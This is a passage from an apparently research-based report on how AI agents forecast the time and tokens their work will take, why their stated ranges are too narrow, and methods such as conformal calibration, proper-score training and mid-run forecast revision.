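These errors seem to conflict, since a longer run normally uses more tokens. Part of the conflict could come from comparing different studies. The time forecasts that were too high came from Fable, Astra, Sol and a few earlier models, while Bai and colleagues tested a mostly different group on different tasks. None of these studies asked one agent to forecast both its time and its tokens on the same jobs before starting, which would be the obvious way to check. Researchers have tested only some of the possible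 explanations.

**Human durations in training text.** Training text contains far more about how long work takes people than about how long it takes models. Garikaparthi thinks this is why GPT-5 and GPT-4o forecast minutes for jobs that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents simply repeat human durations. Across 4,100 sessions, they varied whether the question asked about the agent's own time or a skilled professional's. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For rebuilding one large program, Fable forecast eight hours for itself and 4,000 for a person. The agents were therefore not just repeating human durations. They might still start from a human duration and reduce it by too little, especially on short tasks, where they forecast about the same time for themselves as for a person. Nobody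 has tested that directly.

Agents have no internal clock. Experiments that removed timestamps are a good test of this, and they confirm that agents depend on written evidence of time. Lacking a clock explains why agents misjudge their speed but not why they think they are slow. A clock also wouldn't tell an agent how long future work will take.

Garikaparthi varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. The model's median forecast of its own time was 7.8 times too high at the lowest setting and 3.8 times too high at the highest. The error shrank because the extra reasoning slowed the work and the forecasts didn't rise to match. A similar test with Qwen3-8B is less clear. Its reasoning mode produced three to five times as much text, but the median ratio of forecast to actual time fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. If the work took three times as long, the forecasts must have more than doubled,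 which would mean the model allowed for some of the extra reasoning. Garikaparthi, however, concludes that the forecasts ignored it.

**Text that the model reads again at every step.** If the first call reads *L* tokens and each call adds *g* tokens to the history, which every later call reads again, the total input over *K* calls is

K × L + g × K × (K − 1)/2.

If the first call reads 5,000 tokens (*L*) and each later call reads 2,000 more than the one before (*g*), 20 calls read 480,000 tokens and 40 calls read 1.76 million. An agent that counted each piece of text only once would forecast 43,000 for the 20 calls and 83,000 for the 40. This matches Bai and colleagues' finding that agents underestimated input tokens most and barely raised their forecasts for the largest jobs. Ouyang and colleagues built the same arithmetic into a statistical model, which improved its forecasts once a run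 was under way. That supports the arithmetic, but nobody has tested whether agents leave out this rereading when they forecast. Leaving it out also wouldn't explain why they underestimated output tokens, which they write only once.

Unforeseen steps could explain both kinds of token error, and they are consistent with agents' overconfidence about success. An agent that expects its first fix to work will leave out the repeated edits and tests that follow when it doesn't. Suppose it expects 20 calls of one minute each but makes 40 calls of ten seconds each. It would forecast 20 minutes for a job that takes under seven. The same mistaken plan would make it underestimate its input tokens by a factor of 3.7, even with the correct formula. This is a conjecture, but researchers could check it by asking agents how many steps they expect and how long each will take.

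The token error also overstates the error in the bill, because providers charge much less for text the model has recently read, and agents are most likely to leave this text out of their estimates. Even with the discount, the omission matters, since Bai and colleagues found that re-reading was still the largest part of the cost in Sonnet 4.5's runs.

An honest forecast can look biased if the agent reports a mean and the evaluator treats it as a median. If the errors in AgentTime are roughly lognormal, the typical errors and average overestimates imply a log standard deviation of about 1.2 for Fable and Sol and 1.3 for Astra. If an agent with that much uncertainty honestly reported its mean, it would appear to overestimate by a factor of two or slightly more on the same measure. Fable and Astra overestimated by less than that, so their forecasts may be unbiased. Sol's factor of three is too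 large to explain this way. Similarly, an agent that reported its single most likely token count would underestimate on most jobs.

### From single forecasts to quantiles

A principal can use these errors the way Jørgensen and Sjøberg used errors in past software estimates. Suppose each agent estimates 15 minutes for a new task like those in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's test. If the errors are lognormal, the quantiles are roughly as follows.

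| Agent that says "15 minutes" | P10 | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 3 min | 12 min | 31 min | 52 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 min | 11 min | 32 min | 56 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 min | 5 min | 14 min | 23 min |

The same answer is close to a P80 when it comes from Sol but only slightly above a P50 when it comes from Fable or Astra. Fable's and Astra's forecasts are usually too high, but about a third of their jobs overrun, some by a lot. A principal who halved every forecast after hearing that agents overestimate their time would make these overruns more common.

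These spreads are about twice as wide as in the migration example, where the log standard deviation is 0.6. At 1.2, a migration with a median of 10 days would have an 80% interval of 2 to 47 days. A log standard deviation that high may not apply to such a long job, since half of the test tasks took each agent about 15 minutes or less. If durations vary between runs as much as tokens do, with a log standard deviation of 0.3, chance differences between runs account for only about 6% of the variance. Most of the rest would come from misjudging the task, so better information or forecasting could in principle reduce it. The test can't confirm this split, because each agent did each task only once without a requested duration.

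Single forecasts also can't show whether an agent can identify its risky jobs. An agent might forecast "15 minutes" both for a routine job and for one that could take all day, and both jobs would get the same P90 from the table. Testing that ability requires asking the agent for quantiles.

Ouyang and colleagues tested agents on 48 tasks that they ran many times, asking for a P5, a P50 and a P95 for token use before each start. The range from P5 to P95 should have contained 90% of outcomes but contained only 52.7%. Outcomes outside the range missed it by about 315,000 tokens on average, calculated from the average width and interval score. That is almost as much as the range's average width of 354,000 tokens. A statistical model trained on past runs and adjusted on separate tasks gave ranges about twice as wide, which contained 82% of outcomes. Their interval score was less than half as high,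 so the reduction in misses outweighed the extra width.

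## Why stated ranges are too narrow and what corrects them

The agents' 90% ranges for token use contained only 52.7% of outcomes. People who plan software projects also give ranges that are too narrow, and so do language models when they forecast things unrelated to their own work. This error has several possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### How often the ranges miss

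Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, searched more than 100 projects at six software organisations for effort ranges they could compare with outcomes. About 30% of the projects had minimum and maximum estimates for each activity, but only three also had comparable records of actual effort. The developers on those three had considered it very unlikely that an activity's effort would fall outside its range. *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, reports that these "almost certain" ranges contained 35% of the outcomes for 49 activities. In 13 student projects, 90% ranges contained 62% of the outcomes.

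Optimism alone doesn't explain the professionals' result. The actual effort for their activities fell below the minimum slightly more often than it exceeded the maximum. Many of these errors cancelled out, so each project's total effort came within 15% of its estimate. A project can finish close to its estimate even if most of its ranges were wrong.

The simplest test for language models uses Fermi questions, which ask for a rough magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of these questions, FermiEval, and asked small commercial models for ranges that began and ended at whole powers of ten. The ranges were supposed to contain 99% of the answers but contained about 65%.

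Larger models do better, but their ranges are still too narrow. In QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models 1,000 questions about figures that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and let them search older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of outcomes inside its 90% ranges, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, with 61.5%. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000.

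Suppose an agent estimates the migration's median correctly, and its only error is that its ranges are too narrow. With Gemini's coverage rate, it would report a P90 of 18.0 days, which is actually the P84. The correct P90 is 21.6 days. With DeepSeek's coverage rate, it would report a P90 of 15.0 days, which is actually the P75.

A later test had worse results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on forecasts of simulated worlds, which the researchers could replay 1,000 times to find the true distribution of outcomes. In the strategy game FreeCiv, the models' P5 to P95 ranges contained 22% to 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the stated P75 in 55.8% of cases on average, when they should have in at most 25%. Forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States failed in the same way. The researchers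 used the models' lowest reasoning settings, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

Lee and colleagues point out that a range can miss because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Most quantities in the game grew strongly after the models made their forecasts, and no model did as well as a simple rule that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. In a city simulator, where the rule was less useful, 11 of the 24 models beat it. If an agent has overlooked a whole phase of work, moving its range later may help more than widening it at both ends.

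### Disregard of the stated level

Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 computing students how much effort a programming task would take them, with a minimum and a maximum. They asked each of the four groups for a different level of confidence. If the first group's ranges were right and effort followed a bell curve, the other groups' ranges should have been much wider.

| Confidence requested | Typical width, as a multiple of the estimate | Width needed to match the first group |
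|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Professionals did almost the same. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen paid 62 experienced developers to estimate the effort needed to build a system that recommends running shoes. Half gave 80% ranges, with a typical width of 0.40 times the estimate, and half gave 98% ranges, with a typical width of 0.44 times the estimate. Error records from two sets of past projects and tasks suggest that the 98% ranges should have been about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% ranges.

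Jørgensen concludes that people who give narrow ranges may be ignoring the percentage, because they have no method for telling 80% from 98%, rather than being overconfident. That explains why the width hardly changes with the percentage, but not why it is narrow, since someone who ignored the percentage could just as easily give very wide ranges. Each developer saw only one confidence level, but Jørgensen and colleagues expect that most people would give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both on the same task. This is a good reason to request several quantiles at once.

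Small language models show a similar pattern. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for ranges that would contain 90% of answers, its ranges contained 63%. When they asked for 95% and 99%, the ranges contained 59% and 64%. The interval scores also suggest that the ranges barely changed. The penalty for missing by a given distance doubles between the 90% and 95% levels and rises fivefold between 95% and 99%, and the average score of the three commercial models rose by almost exactly those factors.

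Stronger models respond to the stated coverage level, but not enough. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges as the target rose from 80% to 90% and 95%, but their coverage fell further short of it. When the prompt left out the 90% target, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. A principal should always state the level, but can't assume the agent will meet it.

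### Ignored tails

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model computes a reasonable distribution but can access only part of it each time it answers, which they call a perception tunnel. Suppose the accessible part is a continuous slice at a random position, containing a share β of the probability. The model then reports the quantiles of that slice as if it were the whole distribution, so its coverage is β times the requested level. If β is 0.65, a 90% range contains 59% of outcomes and a 99% range contains 64%.

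A perception tunnel could explain the nearly flat coverage in FermiEval, but so could a model ignoring the requested confidence level. Asking for 50% ranges would distinguish the two explanations. Coverage should drop to about 33% with a perception tunnel, but would stay near 65% if the model ignored the level. Epstein and colleagues asked for no level below 90%, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

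People can give ranges that are too narrow even when they know that similar projects often overrun by a lot. Jørgensen and Moløkken asked 19 teams at a Norwegian company to estimate the same web project and give a range they were "almost sure" of. Nine of the teams first wrote down how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, they recalled that about a third had overrun by 50% or more. Yet they then set their maximum, on average, only 46% above their estimate. One team recalled that 45% of similar projects had taken more than twice the estimated effort, but set its maximum 20% above its estimate.

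The exercise even made the ranges narrower. The ten teams that skipped it gave an average range of 71% to 150% of the estimate, compared with 88% to 146% for the teams that did it. The teams that did it raised the minimum because they recalled that projects rarely finish early, but recalling large overruns hardly changed their maximum. An agent that reads its own record and then chooses a range might make the same mistake, so calculating the range from the record is safer.

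### A preference for informative answers

One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would read a very wide range "as a total lack of competence". To test whether this fear was justified, the researchers showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers. Both had made the same estimates for five tasks and claimed 90% confidence. One had given narrow ranges, which contained three of the five outcomes, and the other had given much wider ranges, which contained four.

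As managers, 35 of the 37 would have preferred the narrow estimates. Yet 17 thought the developer with wide ranges understood the uncertainty better, against 11 who chose the other, so not everyone had misread the records. In a second comparison, both developers gave identical ranges that contained 60% of outcomes, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. The professionals split 15 to 14, with the rest undecided. They seem to penalise developers much more for giving honestly wide ranges than for stating an honest confidence level.

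The students' ranges are consistent with this explanation. Relative to their estimates, the ranges were about twice as wide as the professionals' and contained more of the actual outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that nobody expected narrow ranges from students, though the students had also been taught about overconfidence.

No comparable experiment shows why models give narrow ranges. If the people who rate models' answers during training share the managers' preference, their ratings could teach models to sound precise. Coverage dropped when QuantSightBench's prompt left out the 90% target, which could reflect such a habit or a guess that a lower confidence level was wanted.

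### Asking about a value the principal names

If planners choose narrow ranges to look competent, the principal can choose the values instead and ask only for probabilities. In the migration example, the principal might ask how likely the job is to take more than 10, 15, 20 and 30 days. The correct answers are 50%, 25%, 12% and 3%, so the P80 is between 15 and 20 days and the P90 is between 20 and 30.

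Jørgensen's *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* gives two reasons why it might work to give planners a range and ask how likely the outcome is to fall outside it. Planners can answer directly from past experience, so one who remembers that one project in ten took more than twice its estimate can say "10%". And nobody can judge planners by the width of a range that someone else chose.

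In his experiment with maintenance tasks, one group gave 90% ranges and the other gave the probability that the actual effort would fall between half and double their estimate. Both groups saw the actual effort after every task, and both became better calibrated. The ranges contained 64% of outcomes in the first ten tasks, 70% in the next ten and 81% in the last ten. The group that gave probabilities was off by 6 percentage points in the first ten tasks and by 2 points in each later set.

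Jørgensen then tried both questions on 70 real projects at two Norwegian companies. For 47 projects, estimators gave 90% ranges, which contained 74% of outcomes. For the other 23, they gave the probability that the effort would exceed half the estimate and the probability that it would stay below double. These probabilities averaged 88%, and the reported hit rate was 87%. The 23 projects were also harder to estimate, with an average error of 36% compared with 22% for the other 47.

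The 87% can be read two ways, and the estimators weren't overconfident on either. The 88% is an average over the two questions, so it implies only about a 76% chance that a project lands between half and double its estimate. If 87% is the share of projects that landed in that range (20 of 23), the estimators were too cautious. If it is the share of individual limits that held (40 of 46), they were well calibrated.

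Changing the question did not help estimators identify the riskier projects. With both methods, stated uncertainty correlated weakly with actual error (0.26). Jørgensen also tested only high levels of confidence, and he warns that leading questions can cause new errors. A principal should ask "How likely is it to take more than 17 days?" rather than "Surely it won't take more than 17 days?"

It isn't clear whether the method would help AI agents. Results from ForecastBench-Sim hint that their errors might change direction. Lee and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of 940 events that happened in at most 5% of the city simulator's replays. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. However, the researchers had picked these events because they were rare, and an imprecise forecaster will tend to overestimate events chosen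 that way. The events also included disasters and other things unlike a late finish, so someone still needs to ask agents both kinds of question about the same jobs.

### Widening the range by a calculated amount

Conformal calibration works whatever makes the ranges too narrow, because it measures how far past ranges missed and widens new ones to match. Epstein and colleagues used one set of Fermi questions to calculate the correction and another to test it. After the correction, coverage was close to the requested level for every model. In their summary, they report that the interval score fell 54%. The scores they list for three models imply an average fall of 59% for 99% ranges, 28% for 95% ranges and 25% for 90% ranges. The gain is greatest at 99% because the score penalizes misses most heavily at that level.

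The method can make ranges much wider, which planners may not want. In one of the three industrial projects, the ranges had an average width of 0.35 times the estimate. Jørgensen and colleagues calculated that the width would have needed to be about 3.0 times the estimate to contain 90% of outcomes. For a task estimated at ten hours, the range would span about 30 hours instead of three and a half.

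The correction also treats easy and hard questions alike. Epstein and colleagues moved both ends of every range by the same number of powers of ten, so any allowance for difficulty had to come from the original ranges. In the three industrial projects, the widths of those ranges gave almost no information about difficulty, because ranges that missed the true value were about as wide as those that contained it.

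Models may be a little better at this. After dividing both range width and error by the true answer, Qin and Andriushchenko found that all the models gave wider ranges where their errors were larger. However, the division alone would produce some of that pattern. The number of searches a model made may be a more useful signal. Coverage fell from about 86% when a model made one search to 65% when it made five, probably because models search more when a question is hard. An agent with enough past jobs could calculate separate corrections for jobs that needed little investigation and jobs that needed a lot.

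For a principal with no past jobs, Epstein and colleagues tried a less demanding method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. This raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The interval score improved at 95% and 99% but got worse at 90%. The method works only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

People without records can use a rule of thumb. A NASA handbook cited by Jørgensen and colleagues suggests a range from half to double the estimate once the requirements are known. Jørgensen and colleagues also had five teams estimate a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. Two of the teams' own 90% ranges contained that figure, and four would have if the teams had used the NASA rule.

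### Combining several forecasts

Before those five teams met, each of their 20 members gave a separate 90% range, and only two of the ranges contained 2,400 hours. In *Combination of Software Development Effort Prediction Intervals*, Jørgensen and Moløkken compared three ways of combining the ranges.

| Method | Teams whose range contained the outcome | Width, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
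| Average the minimums and average the maximums | 0 of 5 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Take the lowest minimum and highest maximum | 2 of 5 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Discuss and agree on a range | 2 of 5 | 0.2 to 1.0 |

Averaging failed because nearly everyone had erred in the same direction, and the average of several narrow ranges is still narrow. Discussion produced much narrower ranges than taking the widest limits and did just as well, mainly because it raised the estimates. Members who dealt with customers had been less optimistic than the programmers. One project and five teams are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the comparison shows that combining forecasts helps little when the forecasters share a bias. Several runs of one model probably share more of their bias than colleagues do.

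Averaging can also hide disagreement. If one agent gives 5 to 9 days for a job and another gives 14 to 22, averaging the endpoints produces 9.5 to 15.5 days, which mostly covers durations that neither agent considered likely. Taking quantiles of an equally weighted mixture of the agents' distributions is better because the mixture includes both ranges.

If the perception tunnel is real, asking a single model the same question repeatedly can also correct the range. Epstein and colleagues prove that the quantiles of the model's answers then recover the tails that each answer leaves out. To get a P80, the principal asks for the P80 many times and takes the 80th percentile of the answers. With a β of 0.65, the answers for the migration would run from 10.3 to 19.7 days. The median answer, 13.6 days, is only about the true P70, but the 80th percentile would be 16.6 days, the true P80. The method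 fails if the model gives much the same answer every time, and Epstein and colleagues do not report testing it.

An agent can also combine a model's forecast with a few real cases. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for full distributions of 178 obscure statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models were generally no more accurate than an estimate from five randomly chosen cases. But when the researchers used five cases to update the distributions from one model, o4-mini, the result beat the five cases alone about 70% of the time. An agent with records of only five similar migrations should therefore use them alongside its own judgement.

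### More reasoning

Qin and Andriushchenko ran four models at different levels of reasoning effort. They gave the models background information on each question but no search tool, and asked for 90% ranges.

| Model | Coverage at low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

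Opus gained the most, but it still closed less than a third of the gap to 90%. Its interval score also improved, so it wasn't just giving wider ranges. GPT-5.1's changes were small enough that, with 1,000 questions, they could be due to chance. Renda and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models and larger models tended to be better calibrated. But in all the models they tested, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, so more reasoning may improve ranges on average without helping people tell which ones to trust.

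### Training with a proper score as the reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it earns more of some reward. If the reward is a proper score, honest reports earn the most. Researchers first applied this to answers that are either right or wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. With honest confidence, an answer that has probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so better answers always earn more. Deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence would make the model's confidence perfectly accurate, but it would earn nothing.

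*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as rewards for training a model to forecast events. On 965 new questions, all five trained models had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model. This kind of training could make an agent's stated chance of failure more accurate, but it doesn't teach the agent to give a P80.

For numerical forecasts, the usual reward is the squared error of each answer, which makes ranges worse. It penalises every departure from the outcome separately, so the model learns to give nearly the same number each time, even when the outcome is uncertain. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, instead had the model answer each question 12 times and treated the answers as a distribution. They scored it by

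(average distance between answers and outcome) − ½ × (average distance between pairs of answers),

which is the CRPS of the set. Each answer's reward is the amount by which including it improves the score.

Suppose a job takes 5 days and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. The 8 ranks last by squared error. Under the new reward, the 8 gets 0.36, the same as the 4, because it is the only answer above the outcome. The 3 gets only 0.11.

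Park and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the running time of short programs, the memory use of others and three properties of molecules. They then adjusted the spread of every method's forecasts in the same way. The coverage of 90% ranges was off by an average of 3 percentage points with the new reward, compared with 15 after ordinary training on correct answers and 42 with the squared-error reward. The model trained with the new reward also ranked programs by running time more accurately, with a correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.60 for squared error.

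The reward has a small flaw that the later adjustment would partly hide. The average distance between pairs includes each answer's zero distance from itself, so a set of 12 answers gets only eleven-twelfths of the credit it should for spread. A model that maximised this reward would never predict anything below the true P4 or above the true P96. For the migration, it would report 22.6 days as the P95, when that is really the P91. Leaving out the self-pairs would remove the flaw.

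These results concern how fast a program runs, which is a much simpler question than how long an agent will take to write and test one. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest rewarding models with the interval score on a log scale, but they haven't tried it. Training with either reward requires many finished jobs. Park and colleagues used about 6,000 training examples for each of the two program tasks, and an agent could complete that many ten-minute jobs in 1,000 hours. The same number of ten-day migrations would take more than 160 years, or over a year and a half with 100 agents working in parallel. A developer would therefore have to train mostly on short jobs, and nobody has shown that the resulting calibration carries over to long ones.

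## Revising the range while the work is under way

A range given at the start reflects only what the agent knew then. Each day of work adds evidence, even if nothing notable happens, because the job can no longer take less time than it already has. So the agent should keep updating its quantiles and tell the principal when a change is large enough to affect a decision.

### What an unfinished job reveals

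Suppose the migration is still running at the end of day 15. The original forecast gave this a 25% chance, and the only outcomes left are those in that slowest quarter. If F(t) is the original chance of finishing by day *t*, a migration still running on day *s* finishes by day *t* with probability

(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

A fifth of the slowest quarter lies above the new P80. That is 5% of the original outcomes, so the new P80 equals the old P95, 26.8 days. The new median is 20.0 days.

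| Days elapsed | Median time still needed | P80 of time still needed | P80 finishing day | Chance of meeting a 16.6-day target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 80% |
| 5 | 6.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 77% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 60% |
| 15 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 26.8 | 20% |
| 20 | 5.2 | 12.5 | 32.5 | none |
| 30 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 44.1 | none |

From about day 10 the time still needed stops shrinking, and later it grows. This happens because the distribution has a long tail, and a migration that has lasted 20 days probably has a serious fault. On day 15, subtracting the elapsed time from the original P80 would leave 1.6 days, but the correct P80 for the remaining time is almost 12 days.

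The result depends heavily on the spread. An agent that believed the log standard deviation was 0.3 would give itself, on day 15, a 50% chance of finishing within 1.7 more days and an 80% chance of finishing within 3.8. If the true figure is 0.6, those chances are 21% and 41%, and the agent will keep reporting that it is nearly done. The delay is also evidence about the spread. With the narrower spread, there was only a 9% chance that the work would still be under way on day 15, so an agent that at first thought the two spreads equally likely should now give the wider one a 74% probability.

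A revised range should reflect which steps are finished as well as how much time has passed. Suppose exporting, converting and loading took five days each, twice their medians, and only checking the data remains. If the steps are independent, checking has a median of 2.5 days and a P80 of 4.1. If shared causes account for half the variance in each step's log duration, the fourth step is likely to be slow too, with a median of 4.2 days and a P80 of 6.3. The migration's P80 is therefore about day 19 in the first case and day 21 in the second, both well before the day 26.8 calculated from elapsed time alone.

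The chance of failure also rises the longer a migration goes unfinished. If 15% of such migrations never finish, the chance that this one never will is 41% if it is still unfinished on day 15, and 59% if it is still unfinished on day 20. On day 15 its P50 is day 29, and it no longer has a P80 because the chance that it ever finishes is below 80%.

A forecast can get worse during a long job even if the original was sound. By day 10, half of all such migrations have finished and met the 16.6-day target, and the other half have a 60% chance of meeting it, so the average is still 80%. Over many jobs, an agent's upward and downward revisions should cancel out like this. If its forecasts of the total time rise on average across all its jobs, including the quick ones, the agent could have predicted the rise and should have included it from the start.

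### Asking the agent again at every turn

*BAGEN* is the main test of whether agents can revise their own ranges. Lin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. An agent does the task, and the researchers record every turn and its cost.
2. For each turn except the last, they show the same model the record up to that point, with a summary of what the run has used so far.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper limit for what the run still needs, or answers "impossible".
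4. The researchers compare the answer with what the run went on to use and whether it succeeded.

A run of 12 turns yields 11 forecasts. The agent makes these forecasts in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, it pushes boxes onto targets with a budget of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions that need several searches, with a budget of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it fixes software problems in at most 160 turns. In Warehouse, it manages a company's stock and finances for 24 simulated weeks, and forecasts money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

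The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true remainder, counting only runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

The prompt set no confidence level and the score rewarded narrow ranges, so these rates don't measure calibration. But in all 20 pairings of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, and in 17 they did so at every stage of the run. Within an environment, the weaker models were more optimistic. Skill at the task did not reliably predict skill at forecasting. On Search-R1, for example, Opus answered the most questions correctly, but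 Sonnet's ranges were more often right.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still answered "feasible" more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues conclude that models recognise failure too late, but part of the delay may come from allowing only yes-or-no answers. In the migration with a 15% chance of never finishing, failure becomes more likely than success only after day 17, so a perfect forecaster would answer "feasible" until then. A stated probability would have shown the risk rising much earlier.

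Later answers were sometimes better and sometimes worse. On Sokoban, Gemini's score for telling feasible runs from impossible ones was 40% for its first answers and 62% for its answers over all turns. On SWE-bench, Qwen's score fell from 48% to 35% on the same comparison. The models used the new evidence but sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Training improved the model's feasibility judgments more than its ranges. Lin and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good Sokoban forecasts. Its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges contained the true amount remaining 10.5% of the time before training and 47% of the time after further reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning but no examples, the model either answered "impossible" every time or broke the required format.

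The 47% that Lin and colleagues present as a ceiling applies only to this model on Sokoban. The same kind of training reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% on Warehouse, but produced no usable ranges for successful runs on SWE-bench. Coverage is also easy to raise by widening the ranges. When the ranges in the training examples extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true value, Sokoban coverage reached 90%, but the resulting ranges spanned most of the 2,500-token budget. The skill also transferred poorly between tasks, as models trained on Sokoban or Search-R1 kept only 17–36% of their reward when tested on the other.

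### Forecasting from the record of the run

A principal can get an updated forecast without asking the agent. *TokenCast* forecasts token use with a statistical model trained on finished runs, and updates the forecast after each call to the agent's language model. Ouyang and colleagues built it from 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six language models.

TokenCast describes any block of consecutive calls by three numbers: how many calls it contains (*n*), how much text it adds to the history (*g*), and the tokens it uses beyond rereading its starting history at every call (*b*). When block B follows block A, the calls and the added text simply sum, but the third number becomes

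b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A),

because every call in B rereads what A added. If a failed test leaves 20,000 tokens of output in the history and 15 calls follow, that output adds 300,000 tokens to the total. The model therefore has to predict how many calls remain and how long the history will be. After each call, it relies most on the size of the last input, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress.

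In one recorded run, an agent was repairing a software library. Before it started, TokenCast forecast 195,000 tokens, with a 90% range of 105,000 to 334,000. At the 14th call the agent couldn't reproduce the fault because of an incompatible library, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One call later it had found a workaround, and the forecast fell to 252,000, with a range of 212,000 to 299,000. The run used 243,000 tokens. More than a third of them came after the workaround, while the agent inspected its changes and prepared the files to submit, so a forecast that left out the work after the checks passed would have been far too low.

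In Ouyang and colleagues' repeated runs, this model gave better 90% ranges than the agents did before the start, and its ranges stayed better as the runs went on.

| Forecast | Outcomes inside the range | Average width (tokens) | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before the start | 52.7% | 354,000 | 3.33 million |
| TokenCast, before the start | 82.0% | 753,000 | 1.55 million |
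| Agent, during the run | 77.0% | 232,000 | 0.94 million |
| TokenCast, during the run | 91.2% | 379,000 | 0.57 million |

The comparison favours TokenCast in one respect, because the researchers calibrated only its ranges. The same calibration would probably have improved the agents' coverage too.

Errors fall during a run partly because less work is left to forecast. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, the baseline that always predicts the median of past runs had an average error of 130,000 tokens during the run, 27% lower than before the start. TokenCast's error fell by 44%, from 144,000 to 80,000. The error in the agent's own forecasts fell by only 17%, to 126,000, which was only slightly lower than the baseline's. As a share of the average number of tokens still to be used, TokenCast's error hardly changed (30% to 28%), while the agent's grew from 32% to 44%.

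The outside model offers little advantage in accuracy before the work starts. Across all the tasks and models, its initial error was on average 2% higher than that of the best alternative in each comparison, but its error during the run was 28% lower. This advantage also depends on having relevant records. On an unfamiliar type of task, the model's errors during the run were 1.47 times the agent's, falling to 0.85 times once it had 20 tasks of that type to learn from. A principal with no past records should begin with the agent's forecasts and save the records the outside model needs to replace them.

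Asking the agent for forecasts also uses tokens. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 runs under several token budgets, stopping each run once it was forecast to exceed its budget. When the agent made a forecast after every call, the forecasts used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, more than the work itself. TokenCast used almost no computing time, and with its forecasts as many runs reached their recorded end as under a plain budget limit, with 21% fewer tokens. The replay didn't measure whether the runs that reached their end had solved the problem. An agent that has to make its own forecasts could do so at milestones instead of after every call.

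### Stopping a run that looks likely to fail

The simplest use of a revised forecast is to stop the work. Lin and colleagues tested a rule that ends a run the first time the model answers "impossible". Depending on the model, it saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The rule can save this much even though models recognize failure late, because a long run gives the model many chances to give that answer. The savings were near zero on Search-R1, where most models finished in two to four turns.

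Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each, 40 of them fail, and the rule saves half the cost of the failures but loses three successes. The rule saves $20, so it is worth using only if each success is worth less than about $7. For work like the migration, where success is worth far more than the computing costs, a principal should rarely let such a rule act on its own.

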